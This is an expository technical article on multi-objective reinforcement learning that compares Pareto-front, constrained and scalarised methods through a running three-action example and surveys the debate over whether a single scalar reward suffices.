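# Pareto-front and constraint methods in multi-objective reinforcement learning, and what they do when objectives conflict

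## Several objectives, one agent: the basic ideas

Multi-objective reinforcement learning trains an agent to act when several goals matter at once. A dam operator, for example, wants water for farms, a low risk of floods and plenty of electricity. Researchers keep such goals separate in two main ways. Pareto-front methods compute a set of policies that cannot improve on one objective without getting worse on another, and leave the choice among them for later. Constraint methods maximise one objective while keeping each of the others above a threshold fixed in advance.

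Pareto-front and constraint methods both build on ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts over a series of time steps. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. The surroundings then move to a new state, partly by chance. The agent's policy is the rule that gives its action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The agent learns by trial and error, adjusting its policy to increase the expected total reward without being told which action was right. Most work discounts future rewards, multiplying a reward $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps ahead is multiplied by about 0.35.

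### A reservoir with a single reward

The common way to handle several objectives is to combine them into one reward by hand. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a water reservoir with a hydroelectric plant. Farmers downstream need water in the irrigation season, so the operator must store it through winter and spring, but a full lake raises the risk of flooding on its shores. Generating power is a third objective. An engineer might attach a large penalty to a flood, a positive reward to the power produced at each step, and a negative reward to each step on which irrigation demand goes unmet. The engineer then trains the agent, looks at what it does, changes the numbers and trains again, until the behaviour seems acceptable.

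Hayes and colleagues object to this for five reasons. First, the engineer sees only the policies produced by the few rewards tried, and may miss a far better one. Second, the engineer ends up making decisions that belong to others. The size of the flood penalty determines how much risk a town bears for the sake of the farms, which is a question for a government. The engineer also can't accurately predict the effect of changing a reward, because doubling the reward for power need not double the power. Third, a single score makes the agent's choices harder to explain. If a household robot smashes a vase, an agent with one score can report only that swerving would have lowered its value by, say, 3.451. Separate scores could show that swerving would have nearly eliminated the danger to the vase but added 0.5% to the chance of bumping into the dog, and the owner could then disagree with the estimate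 or with the priority. Fourth, some preferences can't be expressed as a sum of rewards. Fifth, people change their minds, and a single-reward agent then needs retraining.

The first complaint has some experimental support. Hayes and colleagues simulated a dam with two objectives, avoiding floods and meeting water demand, where average inflow fell short of demand. They drew 30 weightings of the objectives uniformly at random and trained one policy for each. The vast majority ended up near the same outcome, about −1.0 on flooding and −10.7 on demand. A multi-objective version of the same training algorithm, which scored policies for being undominated and for differing from one another, produced a wide spread of outcomes in a single training run. Evenly spread weights therefore need not give evenly spread outcomes. However, the dam was a toy problem with one state variable, and drawing weights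 at random is quite unlike how an engineer adjusts them after seeing each result. Two studies on engaging a wet clutch quickly and smoothly, also cited by Hayes and colleagues, are closer to real practice. The earlier study used a single reward and got acceptable results. The later one tried several ways of combining the objectives and found better policies.

The opposing view is Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that maximising the expected sum of one scalar reward can express everything people mean by goals. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, interpret this as the claim that any problem with several objectives can be converted into a problem with one. The conversion needs a function that combines the total for each objective into one number, and then a reward whose sum equals that number. Either step can be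 impossible, infeasible or unwise. For example, a legislature whose members disagree about the value of a landscape cannot specify the function before anyone has seen the options.

### Rewards and values as vectors

The formal model is the multi-objective Markov decision process, which Hayes and colleagues write as

$$\langle S, A, T, \gamma, \mu, \mathbf{R} \rangle .$$

Here $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions. The transition function $T(s,a,s')$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $\mu$ gives the probability of starting in each state. These are the same as in an ordinary Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The difference is that $\mathbf{R}$ returns a list of $d \geq 2$ rewards at each step, one for each objective.

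The value vector of a policy $\pi$ is the list of expected total rewards that the policy earns:

$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = (V_1^{\pi}, \dots, V_d^{\pi}), \qquad V_i^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\mu}\big[\, r_{i,1} + \gamma\, r_{i,2} + \gamma^2\, r_{i,3} + \cdots \big].$$

Here $r_{i,t}$ is the reward for objective $i$ at step $t$. Each entry is the total discounted reward for one objective, averaged over many runs that follow $\pi$ from random starting states. For the reservoir, separate entries would give the expected irrigation, flood and power scores.

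With one objective, the values of any two policies are just two numbers, and either one is larger or they are equal. Vectors lack this property. If $\pi$ does better than $\pi'$ on irrigation and worse on flooding, neither policy is better as such, and the model contains nothing that could settle the matter. Value vectors therefore give only a partial ordering: some pairs of policies have a winner and others do not. The pairs that do have a winner are those in which one policy Pareto-dominates the other, meaning that it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one:

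$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} \succ_P \mathbf{V}^{\pi'} \iff \big(\forall i:\ V_i^{\pi} \geq V_i^{\pi'}\big) \ \wedge\ \big(\exists i:\ V_i^{\pi} > V_i^{\pi'}\big).$$

The Pareto front is what remains after one throws out every dominated policy. With $\Pi$ for the set of available policies,

$$PF(\Pi) = \{\pi \in \Pi \mid \text{there is no } \pi' \in \Pi \text{ with } \mathbf{V}^{\pi'} \succ_P \mathbf{V}^{\pi}\}.$$

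Discarding dominated policies is safe under a mild assumption about the user's utility function, which turns a value vector into one number for how much the user likes it. The assumption is that this number never falls when one objective rises and the rest stay the same. A dominated policy can then never have higher utility than the policy that dominates it. Choosing among the policies on the Pareto front requires either the utility function itself or a person who looks at the options and picks one.

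The front depends on the distribution of starting states, $\mu$. With a single objective, some policy is best from every starting state, but Roijers and colleagues point out that with several objectives, changing $\mu$ can alter which policies belong in the solution. The front also depends on the set of allowed policies, $\Pi$, and in particular on whether the agent may choose at random.

### Three actions, with and without a coin

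A small example, used again in later sections, shows how much random choice matters. In each one-step episode, the agent picks A, B or C and receives a task score and a safety score. A gives (10, 0), B gives (0, 10) and C gives (4, 4).

Suppose first that the agent must choose a single action. The reachable set is then three separate points. A scores highest on task and lowest on safety, B scores lowest on task and highest on safety, and C falls between them on both. No point dominates another, so all three lie on the Pareto front.

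Now let the agent pick A, B and C with probabilities $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_C$. Its value vector becomes

$$\mathbf{V} = (10p_A + 4p_C,\ \ 10p_B + 4p_C),$$

and the reachable set fills out into a triangle with the three old points as its corners. Tossing a fair coin between A and B gives (5, 5) on average, which dominates C. The same trick works on every policy that uses C at all: take the probability on C, split it equally between A and B, and both averages go up. The front is now the straight edge from (10, 0) to (0, 10), where the two scores add up to 10, and C lies inside that edge with a total of only 8.

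| Policy | Average (task, safety) | On the front, one fixed action | On the front, random choice allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | (10, 0) | yes | yes |
| Always B | (0, 10) | yes | yes |
| Always C | (4, 4) | yes | no |
| A or B, equal chance | (5, 5) | not available | yes |

The coin toss yields (5, 5) only on average, since each episode yields either (10, 0) or (0, 10). For a user who cares only about the worse of the two scores, the coin toss gives 5 and C gives 4 when judged by long-run averages. Judged episode by episode, the coin toss gives 0 every time and C still gives 4. Averages suit a task that repeats many times with the gains and losses falling on the same person, but they are a poor fit for a patient who goes through the treatment once. Hayes and colleagues also expect that patients would object to a random selection of medicines, and they rule out any reservoir policy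 with some chance of opening the gates and draining the lake, however good its other outcomes.

The example is similar to one that Roijers and colleagues adapt from Douglas White's *Multi-objective infinite-horizon discounted Markov decision processes* (1982). In that example, the agent acts forever in a single state, and its three actions give rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). The agent does not need to flip a coin, because it can alternate between the first two actions. With $\gamma = 0.9$, always taking the third action has value (10, 10), while alternating has value of about (15.8, 14.2). Alternating dominates whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 0.5. An alternating policy has to keep track of time, whereas in an ordinary discounted problem, policies that depend only on the current state are always enough. In one-step episodes, the agent cannot alternate within an episode, so it has to randomize.

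### Thresholds in place of a front

A constrained Markov decision process asks for less than a front. It singles out one objective to maximise and attaches a threshold $c_i$ to each of the others:

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi} V_1^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_i^{\pi} \geq c_i \ \text{ for } i = 2, \dots, d .$$

The goal is to find the policy that does best on objective 1 among those that do well enough on objectives 2 to $d$. Work on safety usually states the constraints as upper limits on costs, which is equivalent with the signs reversed. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), for example, gives each cost its own limit. A policy that meets all the constraints is called feasible. In *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, a policy is feasible if its expected total cost over an episode is at most a threshold $\kappa$.

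The thresholds express a strict preference. As Roijers and colleagues describe it, any policy that fails a constraint ranks below every policy that meets them all, no matter how well it does on the other objectives. The feasible policies can then be ranked by a single number, which largely removes the ordering problem.

In the small example, let the agent maximise task subject to a safety score of at least 4. If it must choose a single action, B and C are feasible, and C is better, with (4, 4). If it may randomise, it can pick A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, for an average of (6, 4). When the threshold rises to 5, the agent limited to one action has only B left, and its task score drops from 4 to 0. The randomising agent moves to (5, 5), so its task score drops only from 6 to 5. Randomising lets the task score fall gradually as the threshold rises. The agent needs to mix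 only two actions here, which fits a theorem in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* that if some policy meets $M$ constraints, there is an optimal policy that uses at most $M$ more actions than a policy without random choice.

Like the value vector, the constraint applies to an average over episodes. The policy with value (6, 4) satisfies "safety at least 4" even though it scores 0 on safety in six episodes out of ten.

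### Three meanings of conflict

Writers in this field say that objectives "conflict" in at least three senses, and the remedies differ.

A *trade-off* is a conflict in the problem itself, which no training method can remove. Along the edge from A to B, each extra point on task lowers safety by one point.

*Infeasible thresholds* are requirements that no available policy can meet together. Thresholds of at least 6 on both scores are infeasible because the two averages never add up to more than 10. An agent can meet thresholds of at least 5 on both, but only by randomising.

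*Gradient conflict* occurs during training when, at the current point, the parameter update that helps one objective hurts another. It can arise even where both objectives could still improve. For example, a policy might have one adjustable score per action and currently pick C nearly always. The update for task shifts probability from B towards A, and the update for safety does the opposite. The two largely cancel, although shifting probability from C towards both A and B would raise both averages.

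### Where the ideas came from

White's 1982 paper, from operations research, tried to extend the Bellman equation to vectors. In an ordinary problem, the equation works backwards from the end and gives each state the highest value that any action can achieve, counting the immediate reward plus the expected best value of the next state. White replaced each best value with a set of undominated vectors. Many later algorithms rest on this scheme, and one published as late as 2022 used White's equations explicitly. But Mifrani (2023), in *A Counterexample and a Corrective to the Vector Extension*, showed that White's central theorem is false in general. The counterexample has two states, two actions and 64 policies. Its true front holds six value vectors, but White's equations produce thirteen. White considered only policies that depend on the present state and the time, and none of these achieves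 the seven extra vectors, such as (30.0, −7.8). The extra vectors arise because the equations combine a separate continuation for each possible next state, and an agent following such a plan may have to remember which state it passed through. The theorem does hold if actions have deterministic outcomes, if the horizon is no longer than three time steps, or if policies may remember past states.

Researchers began studying multiple objectives in reinforcement learning itself in the 1990s. In *Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998) gave learning algorithms for vector rewards under a fixed rule that ranks any two vectors. Their example is a hungry donkey midway between two plates of food. If it walks to one plate, a thief may take the other, so a donkey unwilling to lose either stays put and starves. They propose a constrained problem in which the donkey loses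 as few plates as possible while eating enough to live. They also discuss a weighted sum of food eaten and plates protected, and Pareto optimality for cases where no natural weights exist, so the paper covers most of the options that researchers still debate.

The standard reference for constrained methods is Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), which considers a single controller that minimises one cost subject to inequality constraints on others. Its examples are delays, losses and throughput. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) still uses Altman's definition of the constrained problem.

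By 2013 the literature on multiple objectives had grown, but there was little agreement on what counted as a solution. Many authors took the Pareto front as the answer. Roijers and colleagues proposed deriving the answer from what is known about the user's utility function, whether the agent may randomise, and whether the user needs one policy or several. In their analysis, computing the full Pareto front is necessary only when the utility function may be nonlinear, the agent may not randomise, and the user wants a set of policies to choose from.

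## Deciding whether a weighted sum is enough

A weighted sum multiplies the reward for each objective by a fixed weight and adds the results:

$$r_{\mathbf{w}}(s,a) = w_1 r_1(s,a) + \dots + w_d r_d(s,a), \qquad w_i \geq 0, \quad w_1 + \dots + w_d = 1 .$$

A weighted sum produces an ordinary reward, so any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise it. Most other methods need more computation, memory or tuning, so it is worth checking first whether a weighted sum is enough. That depends mainly on whether the designer knows the user's preferences and they are linear, whether the user cares about the average over many runs or about each run, and whether the policy may choose at random.

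Hayes and colleagues use the term "utility-based approach" for starting from these questions, as Roijers and colleagues proposed. They contrast it with an older, axiomatic approach, which takes the Pareto front to be the solution by definition. They object that the front is often too large to compute, and that the axiomatic approach makes it hard to use what the designer knows about the user, so much of the effort may go into policies the user would never want. However, the axiomatic approach assumes little. A designer who wrongly assumes the user's preferences are linear may discard the policy the user would have chosen, and nothing in the training will reveal the mistake.

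### What the designer knows about the user

Preferences are linear when one more unit of an objective is always worth the same amount, however much of it the user already has. Hayes and colleagues give the example of goods traded on an open market, where the weights are prices. In many technical problems, preferences are not linear. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) gives the example of a device that transmits data. Its hardware wear grows more than proportionally with how often it transmits, so no fixed price per transmission captures the maintenance cost. Thresholds also make preferences non-linear, since an extra point of safety matters a great deal just below the threshold and not at all above it.

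If the preferences are linear and the weights are known, one training run with the weighted reward solves the problem. If the preferences are linear but the weights will only become known later, as with fluctuating prices, the designer needs a convex coverage set, which contains a best policy for every choice of weights. In the example from the previous section, where action A gives a task score and a safety score of (10, 0), B gives (0, 10) and C gives (4, 4), the set {A, B} is enough because A is best when the task score has a weight of at least one half and B is best otherwise.

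The table below adapts a classification that Hayes and colleagues adopted from earlier work. "Increasing" means that utility rises whenever one objective improves and none gets worse.

| Utility | Random choice | Utility known before training | Utility not yet known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | allowed or not | one deterministic policy | convex coverage set of deterministic policies |
| Any increasing function | not allowed | one deterministic policy, which may need to depend on time or the past | a deterministic policy for every value vector on the Pareto front, again possibly depending on time or the past |
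| Any increasing function | allowed | a mixture of deterministic policies | convex coverage set of deterministic policies, to be mixed as needed |

Even for a user with non-linear preferences (the last row), the designer can compute the same small set that serves linear preferences, provided the agent may randomise among the policies in it. In the small example, mixing just A and B yields the entire front. All of this assumes that the user judges a policy by its averages.

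### Averages or single runs

Let $\mathbf{G}$ be the vector of total rewards from a single run. It varies from run to run, and its average is the value vector $\mathbf{V}^{\pi}$. A utility function $u$ can enter before or after the averaging:

$$\underbrace{u\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathbf{G}]\big)}_{\text{utility of expected returns}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[u(\mathbf{G})\big]}_{\text{expected utility of returns}}$$

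Researchers call the first criterion "scalarised expected returns" (SER) and the second "expected scalarised returns" (ESR). For a linear $u$ they are equal, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. For a nonlinear $u$ they can rank policies in opposite orders. The user from the previous section who cares only about the worse score has $u = \min(\text{task}, \text{safety})$. For this user, the coin toss between A and B scores 5 under SER and 0 under ESR, while C scores 4 under both.

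Hayes and colleagues illustrate the choice with a commuter. If the employer is flexible, an early arrival one day can offset a late one on another, so the commuter should judge the average journey time. If the employer fines every late arrival, the commuter should judge each journey separately.

A user who judges each run also doesn't need random policies. The expected utility of a mixture is the average of the expected utilities of the policies in it, so it can't be higher than that of the best policy in the mixture. In the example, an agent that picks C with probability $p_C$ has an expected minimum of $4p_C$, which is highest when it always picks C. But reinforcement learning researchers have studied this criterion much less. As of 2021, according to Hayes and colleagues, researchers had not yet defined a coverage set for it.

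A third possibility is to apply the utility function to the reward at each step and add up the results. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, give the example of a car that hits things. The risk of injury rises steeply with the force of an impact, and many light bumps do not add up to one violent crash, so it makes sense to calculate the harm from each impact separately before adding. They argue that a single problem may need all three criteria at once, and that current methods cannot handle this.

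The main example is a work schedule in which three employees rotate among three tasks that expose them to a toxic substance, changing tasks at most once a day for 30 days. An employee's average daily dose is the task's toxicity multiplied by one minus the employee's skill. The most skilled employee (0.75) receives 17.5 units a day on the most toxic task (70), safely below 25, the daily dose around which the utility for acute exposure drops steeply. But after 30 days on that task, the total is 525, well above the 400 around which the utility for longer exposure drops. The second employee (skill 0.6) could take over on some days, but would receive 28 units on each of them, which is above the daily level. A schedule that keeps daily doses low can therefore lead to too much exposure over the month, and sharing the task to reduce that total can push daily doses too high. The usual methods make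 the designer choose one timescale and ignore the others.

### Do weighted sums miss parts of the front?

Papers on multi-objective reinforcement learning often state that a weighted sum cannot find policies in "concave" or "non-convex" parts of the Pareto front, where the front dips inward. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Murillo-González, Ali and Liu, 2026) gives this as a reason for abandoning weighted sums in robotics. The small example shows when the claim is true.

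Give task a weight of $w$ and safety a weight of $1-w$. The weighted scores are then $10w$ for A, $10(1-w)$ for B and 4 for C. If the agent must stick to one action, C is on the front, but

$$\max\big(10w,\ 10(1-w)\big) \geq 5 > 4 \quad \text{for every } w \text{ between 0 and 1},$$

so either A or B always beats it. No choice of weights selects C, and the claim holds. If the agent may randomise, the coin toss between A and B dominates C, which drops off the front. The weighted sum still never selects C, but now it is right not to.

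The same is true of any discounted problem with finitely many states and actions in which all the objectives share the same transition probabilities. If the agent may randomise, the value vectors it can reach form a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and finitely many corners, such as a triangle or a cube. Each corner is the value vector of a deterministic policy. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, prove this assuming that the agent has some chance of starting in every state. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves it without that assumption and adds that policies with memory cannot reach any further value vectors. Luo and Pappas prove a version for average cost per step, assuming that under every policy whose action depends only on the current state, the system settles into a single group of recurring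 states.

The proof rests on the occupancy measure $\rho(s,a)$, the discounted share of time that a policy spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. Whatever the policy, these shares are non-negative and satisfy one balance equation for each state $s'$:

$$\sum_{a} \rho(s',a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} T(s,a,s')\,\rho(s,a).$$

The left side is the time spent in $s'$. The right side counts the ways of getting there, either by starting in $s'$ or by moving to it from another step. Conversely, any non-negative solution of these equations belongs to some policy. Since the equations are linear, their solutions form a polytope, and its corners belong to deterministic policies. The value for each objective is also linear in the shares:

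$$V_i = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\, r_i(s,a).$$

A linear map turns a polytope into another polytope, which gives the result.

It follows that in such a problem every policy on the Pareto front is optimal for some set of strictly positive weights. Grand-Clément's proof takes an undominated value vector $\mathbf{V}$ and asks for the largest possible sum of objectives among reachable vectors that are at least as good as $\mathbf{V}$ on every objective. The only candidate is $\mathbf{V}$ itself, since any other would dominate it. This is a linear programme, so each requirement "at least $V_i$" has a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda_i \geq 0$, a price on falling short of it. With these prices in place the requirements can be dropped, and $\mathbf{V}$ maximises

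$$\sum_i (1+\lambda_i)\, V'_i$$

over all reachable vectors $\mathbf{V}'$. The weights $1+\lambda_i$ are all positive, and dividing them by their total makes them sum to one.

The common claim holds for deterministic policies, which is narrower than its usual wording. The polytope theorem doesn't cover problems with infinitely many states, such as most in robotics, but the reachable averages are still convex if the agent may toss a weighted coin before each run to choose between two policies and follow the chosen one throughout. The averages then cover the line between the two value vectors, so the front can't dip between them. A dip can appear in robotics if the designer wants a single neural network and rules out switching between networks from run to run. That requirement may be sensible, but the limitation then comes from the permitted policies as well as from the weighted sum.

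If the objectives have different transition probabilities, the set of reachable averages is still convex, but some points on the front may require policies with memory. Grand-Clément notes that finding the best policy is then NP-hard, even for two equally weighted objectives. An efficient general method is therefore unlikely to exist.

### What weights still cannot do

A policy can be optimal for some weights, yet training with those weights may not produce it. In the small example, every weight on task above one half gives A, and every weight below gives B. At exactly one half, every policy on the edge from A to B ties for first place with a weighted score of 5, so training might return A, B, or anything between them. No weight reliably produces (6, 4). Larger problems have more corners, but almost every choice of weights still leads to a corner, and the points between corners appear only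 as ties.

To get a point between two corners, the agent has to mix the policies on either side. Luo and Pappas show that in their setting neighbouring corners of the polytope of occupancy measures belong to policies that differ in only one state, so the agent needs to randomise only there. The right probability is not simply the desired mixture, because the two policies may visit that state at different rates. Suppose the designer wants a share $b$ of the first policy's long-run outcome and $1-b$ of the second's, and the policies spend fractions $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ of their time in the state where they differ. The agent should then take the first policy's action there with probability

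$$\alpha = \frac{b\,\nu_1}{b\,\nu_1 + (1-b)\,\nu_2}.$$

With $\nu_1 = 0.4$, $\nu_2 = 0.1$ and an even split of outcomes, $\alpha$ is 0.8. The first policy returns to the state four times as often as the second, so each choice of its action takes up a quarter as much time, and the agent must choose it four times as often.

The effect of a weight also depends on the units of the rewards. Li and colleagues point out that an objective measured on a much larger scale can dominate the sum even with a small weight. If the designer in the small example recorded task scores in units a hundred times smaller, A would give (1000, 0). A weight of 0.01 on task would still select A, with a weighted score of 10 against 9.9 for B. Rescaling the rewards can remove this distortion, but the designer must first know the range of each objective, which depends on policies the agent has not yet learned.

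Even with sensible units, a weight is a poor guide to the outcome. Raising the weight on task from 0.49 to 0.51 moves the outcome from one end of the front to the other, and raising it further to 0.99 changes nothing. The simulated dam in the previous section behaved similarly. A weight sets the rate at which one objective is traded for another. People who say that safety should "count for 60%" often have a particular outcome in mind, and there may be no weight that produces it.

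### Chebyshev scalarisation

Chebyshev scalarisation (also spelled Tchebycheff) replaces the sum with a distance. The designer picks a "utopia point" $\mathbf{z}^*$, whose entries are at or slightly beyond the best value attainable on each objective separately. The agent then minimises its largest weighted shortfall from that point:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{i}\ w_i\,\big(z_i^* - V_i^{\pi}\big).$$

In the small example, let the utopia point be (10, 10) and give both objectives a weight of one half. A falls short by 10 on safety, for a weighted shortfall of 5, and B does the same on task. C falls short by 6 on each, for a weighted shortfall of 3. If the agent must choose a single action, the rule selects C, which no weighted sum can do. If it may randomise, the rule selects the even mixture of A and B, with a weighted shortfall of 2.5. Other weights select other points on the edge between A and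 B. A weight of $w$ on task gives average scores of exactly $(10w,\ 10(1-w))$, so a weight of 0.6 gives the (6, 4) that was out of reach before. This exact match between weights and scores is specific to the example, but the rule can reach points between corners in general.

Every policy on the front minimises the largest weighted shortfall from the utopia values for some choice of weights. This rule can also return policies that are not on the front, because it depends only on the objective with the largest weighted shortfall. With equal weights and the same utopia value for both objectives, the rule maximises the lower of the two scores. Grand-Clément gives an example in which (1, 1) and (1, 2) tie under that rule, although the second dominates the first. Choosing the tied policy with the largest total score rules out dominated policies.

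A more serious cost is that the standard algorithms no longer apply. They rely on the Bellman equation, which chooses the best continuation without looking back at the rewards already collected. Suppose the user cares about each run, and let $\mathbf{R}^-$ be the rewards collected so far and $\mathbf{R}^+$ the rewards still to come. For a non-linear utility function, as Hayes and colleagues explain, the agent cannot value the two parts separately:

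$$\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\big[u(\mathbf{R}^- + \mathbf{R}^+)\big] \neq u(\mathbf{R}^-) + \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\big[u(\mathbf{R}^+)\big].$$

Suppose the agent in the small example acts twice in each run, without discounting, and its utility is the lower of its two total scores. Choosing A and then B gives totals of (10, 10) and a utility of 10, although each step taken separately has a utility of 0. An agent that judged one step at a time would choose C twice and finish with 8. The right second action also depends on the first, even if nothing else has changed. It is B after A, and A after B. The agent can handle this if its state includes the running totals, but there may be very many possible totals, and it has to learn what to do for each.

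If the user cares about expected returns and the problem is finite and fully known, the designer can optimise the occupancy measure directly instead of using the Bellman equation. For example, maximising the lowest of several expected returns is then a linear programme.

Deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by following gradients, runs into a different difficulty. The gradient of a maximum comes only from the objective that is currently worst. When a different objective becomes the worst, the gradient jumps, and training can become unstable. An existing remedy replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation. In the version that Murillo-González and colleagues use, with each return $\bar r_i$ rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the agent maximises

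$$-\mu_{\text{s}} \log \sum_i \exp\!\left(\frac{w_i (z_i^* - \bar r_i)}{\mu_{\text{s}}}\right),$$

where $\mu_{\text{s}}$ controls the smoothness. A value near 0 gives almost the original Chebyshev rule, with its jumps. A large value gives almost a weighted sum, with its blind spots. In the small example with equal weights and a single fixed action, C wins at $\mu_{\text{s}} = 0.1$, but at $\mu_{\text{s}} = 1$ both A and B beat it again.

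Their 2026 method, PASTA, adds a way to change the smoothness during training. It sharpens the rule as training proceeds, but measures how far the objectives' gradients oppose one another and relaxes the rule when the opposition is strong. Murillo-González and colleagues tested the method on a ground robot that had to search an area visually while limiting its own exposure, on quadrotors avoiding moving obstacles, and on standard simulated control tasks. They report that it found trade-offs that weighted sums missed and that fixed non-linear rules were too unstable to learn. By the argument above, a user who cares only about averages might also get some of those trade-offs by mixing policies that a weighted sum does find. A robot on a single search mission is a better case for the method, since a mixture could make that mission either reckless or timid, and a good average over many missions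 would be of little use.

### Can a single reward always do the job?

A weighted sum is one way to combine objectives into a single reward. A cleverer reward might avoid its limits, but researchers have argued for years over whether a suitable one always exists. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesise that intelligence and its associated abilities can arise from maximising a reward. A squirrel that minimises hunger, for example, needs perception to identify good nuts, memory to find them again and social skill to stop others from stealing them. The paper states that a single reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives", different trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk. It treats multi-objective learning as a special case whose solutions do not usually generalise.

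Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that a single reward is the special case, a reward vector of length one. They argue that weighted sums miss concave parts of the front, and that some preferences can't be expressed as a single number, such as a lexicographic preference, under which a second objective matters only for breaking ties on the first. They also point out that an agent that sees separate rewards, unlike one that sees only the total, can learn about goals it is not currently pursuing and switch quickly when its priorities change. They consider a single reward too likely to produce unsafe or unethical behaviour in a general-purpose AI.

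The two sides are partly addressing different questions. Silver and colleagues say that their hypothesis differs from Sutton's reward hypothesis, which concerns the goals that a reward can express. A squirrel could develop all its abilities by pursuing one reward even if no reward could express some human goals. Vamplew and colleagues accept that one reward may suffice for knowledge, learning and imitation, and their objection about concave regions matters only when the agent is not allowed to randomise. Their point about switching goals does not depend on any such condition, and is probably the most useful to a designer.

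*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) proves that a single Markovian reward, one that depends only on the latest step, can express a person's goals if and only if their preferences meet five conditions. Four are the standard conditions of expected utility theory. The fifth requires that adding the same step before two possible futures scales the difference in value between them by a fixed factor, which acts as the discount.

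Multi-objective preferences often violate independence, one of the standard conditions. Under independence, someone who likes X at least as much as Y should also like a coin toss between X and Z at least as much as one between Y and Z. Suppose the goal is to maximise the average task score while keeping the average safety score at 4 or above. If A has task and safety scores of (10, 0) and B has (0, 10), B is preferable because A is not feasible. Mixing each option evenly with B leaves B at (0, 10) but moves A to (5, 5), which is feasible and has a higher task score, so the preference reverses. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constrained problems can violate independence. Ranking options by the lower of their two averages also violates it, because A and B tie at 0 but an even mixture of them scores 5.

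When the user judges each run separately, the expected utility of returns satisfies the four standard conditions by construction. Bowling and colleagues describe a reward that works for any preference of this kind, which gives the agent the change in utility at each step. In the two-step example, the agent would receive 0 for choosing A and then 10 for choosing B, because only the second step raises the lower total. This reward depends on the past, so it is Markovian only if the state includes the running totals. Silver and colleagues are therefore right that a single reward can represent an aversion to risk, since their definition of an agent allows it to act on its whole history. If the user instead judges averages by a non-linear rule, adding memory does not help, because the preference still violates independence.

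For states without such additions, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that if a Markovian reward ranks all policies in the same order as a multi-objective goal, some weighted sum of the original rewards does too. Apart from degenerate cases, no Markovian reward can therefore match the rankings given by lexicographic goals, maximising the lowest value, counting how many thresholds a policy meets, or maximising one objective subject to a threshold on another. They compare the result to economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem that a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities if the preferences of the group and its members obey expected utility theory and the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are.

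Whether a weighted sum is enough depends largely on whether the reward must rank *all* policies correctly or only make one chosen policy optimal. The weaker requirement is trivial to meet for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. Skalse and Abate defend the stronger one by arguing that training in complex environments seldom finds the optimum, so a reward has to rank imperfect policies correctly too. The weaker requirement would also force the designer to know the desired policy before writing the reward, when finding that policy was the purpose of training.

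Random policies are a problem even under the weaker requirement. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) notes that a constrained goal may have only random optimal policies, whereas a single reward always has a deterministic one. In the small example with safety at least 4, the best policy mixes A and B to reach (6, 4). Any reward that makes this mixture optimal also makes A optimal, even though A violates the constraint. Methods that turn constraints into weighted penalties have the same problem.

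Budgets, legal limits and safety standards usually come as thresholds, and the people who set them may be unable or unwilling to say how much task performance a point of safety is worth. Someone who regards independence as part of being rational may still conclude that the constrained goal is badly stated and that the user should specify this trade-off. The theorems establish what is lost by using a single reward in such cases, but not whether to revise the goal or give up the single reward.

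Even a user with perfectly linear preferences can run into trouble if the objectives have different discount factors. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, imagines an agent that chooses each day between work and play. Play gives a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, so its pleasure lies mostly in the present. Work gives 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted totals gives these values:

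| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 3.20 |
| Play today and tomorrow, then work every day | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play for one day and then work. But the next day the agent faces the same choice with the same values, so it plays again and keeps playing forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that this is unavoidable in general. The theorem assumes that the individual and combined preferences obey expected utility theory and are consistent over time, so that today's ranking of tomorrow's actions matches tomorrow's. It also assumes that the combined preference is indifferent between options whenever every objective is, that it depends on each objective, and that the method of combining works for any set of objectives. By Harsanyi's theorem, the combined value must then be a weighted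 sum with fixed weights. Consistency over time also requires the combined discount factor to equal that of each objective, which is impossible if the objectives have different discount factors.

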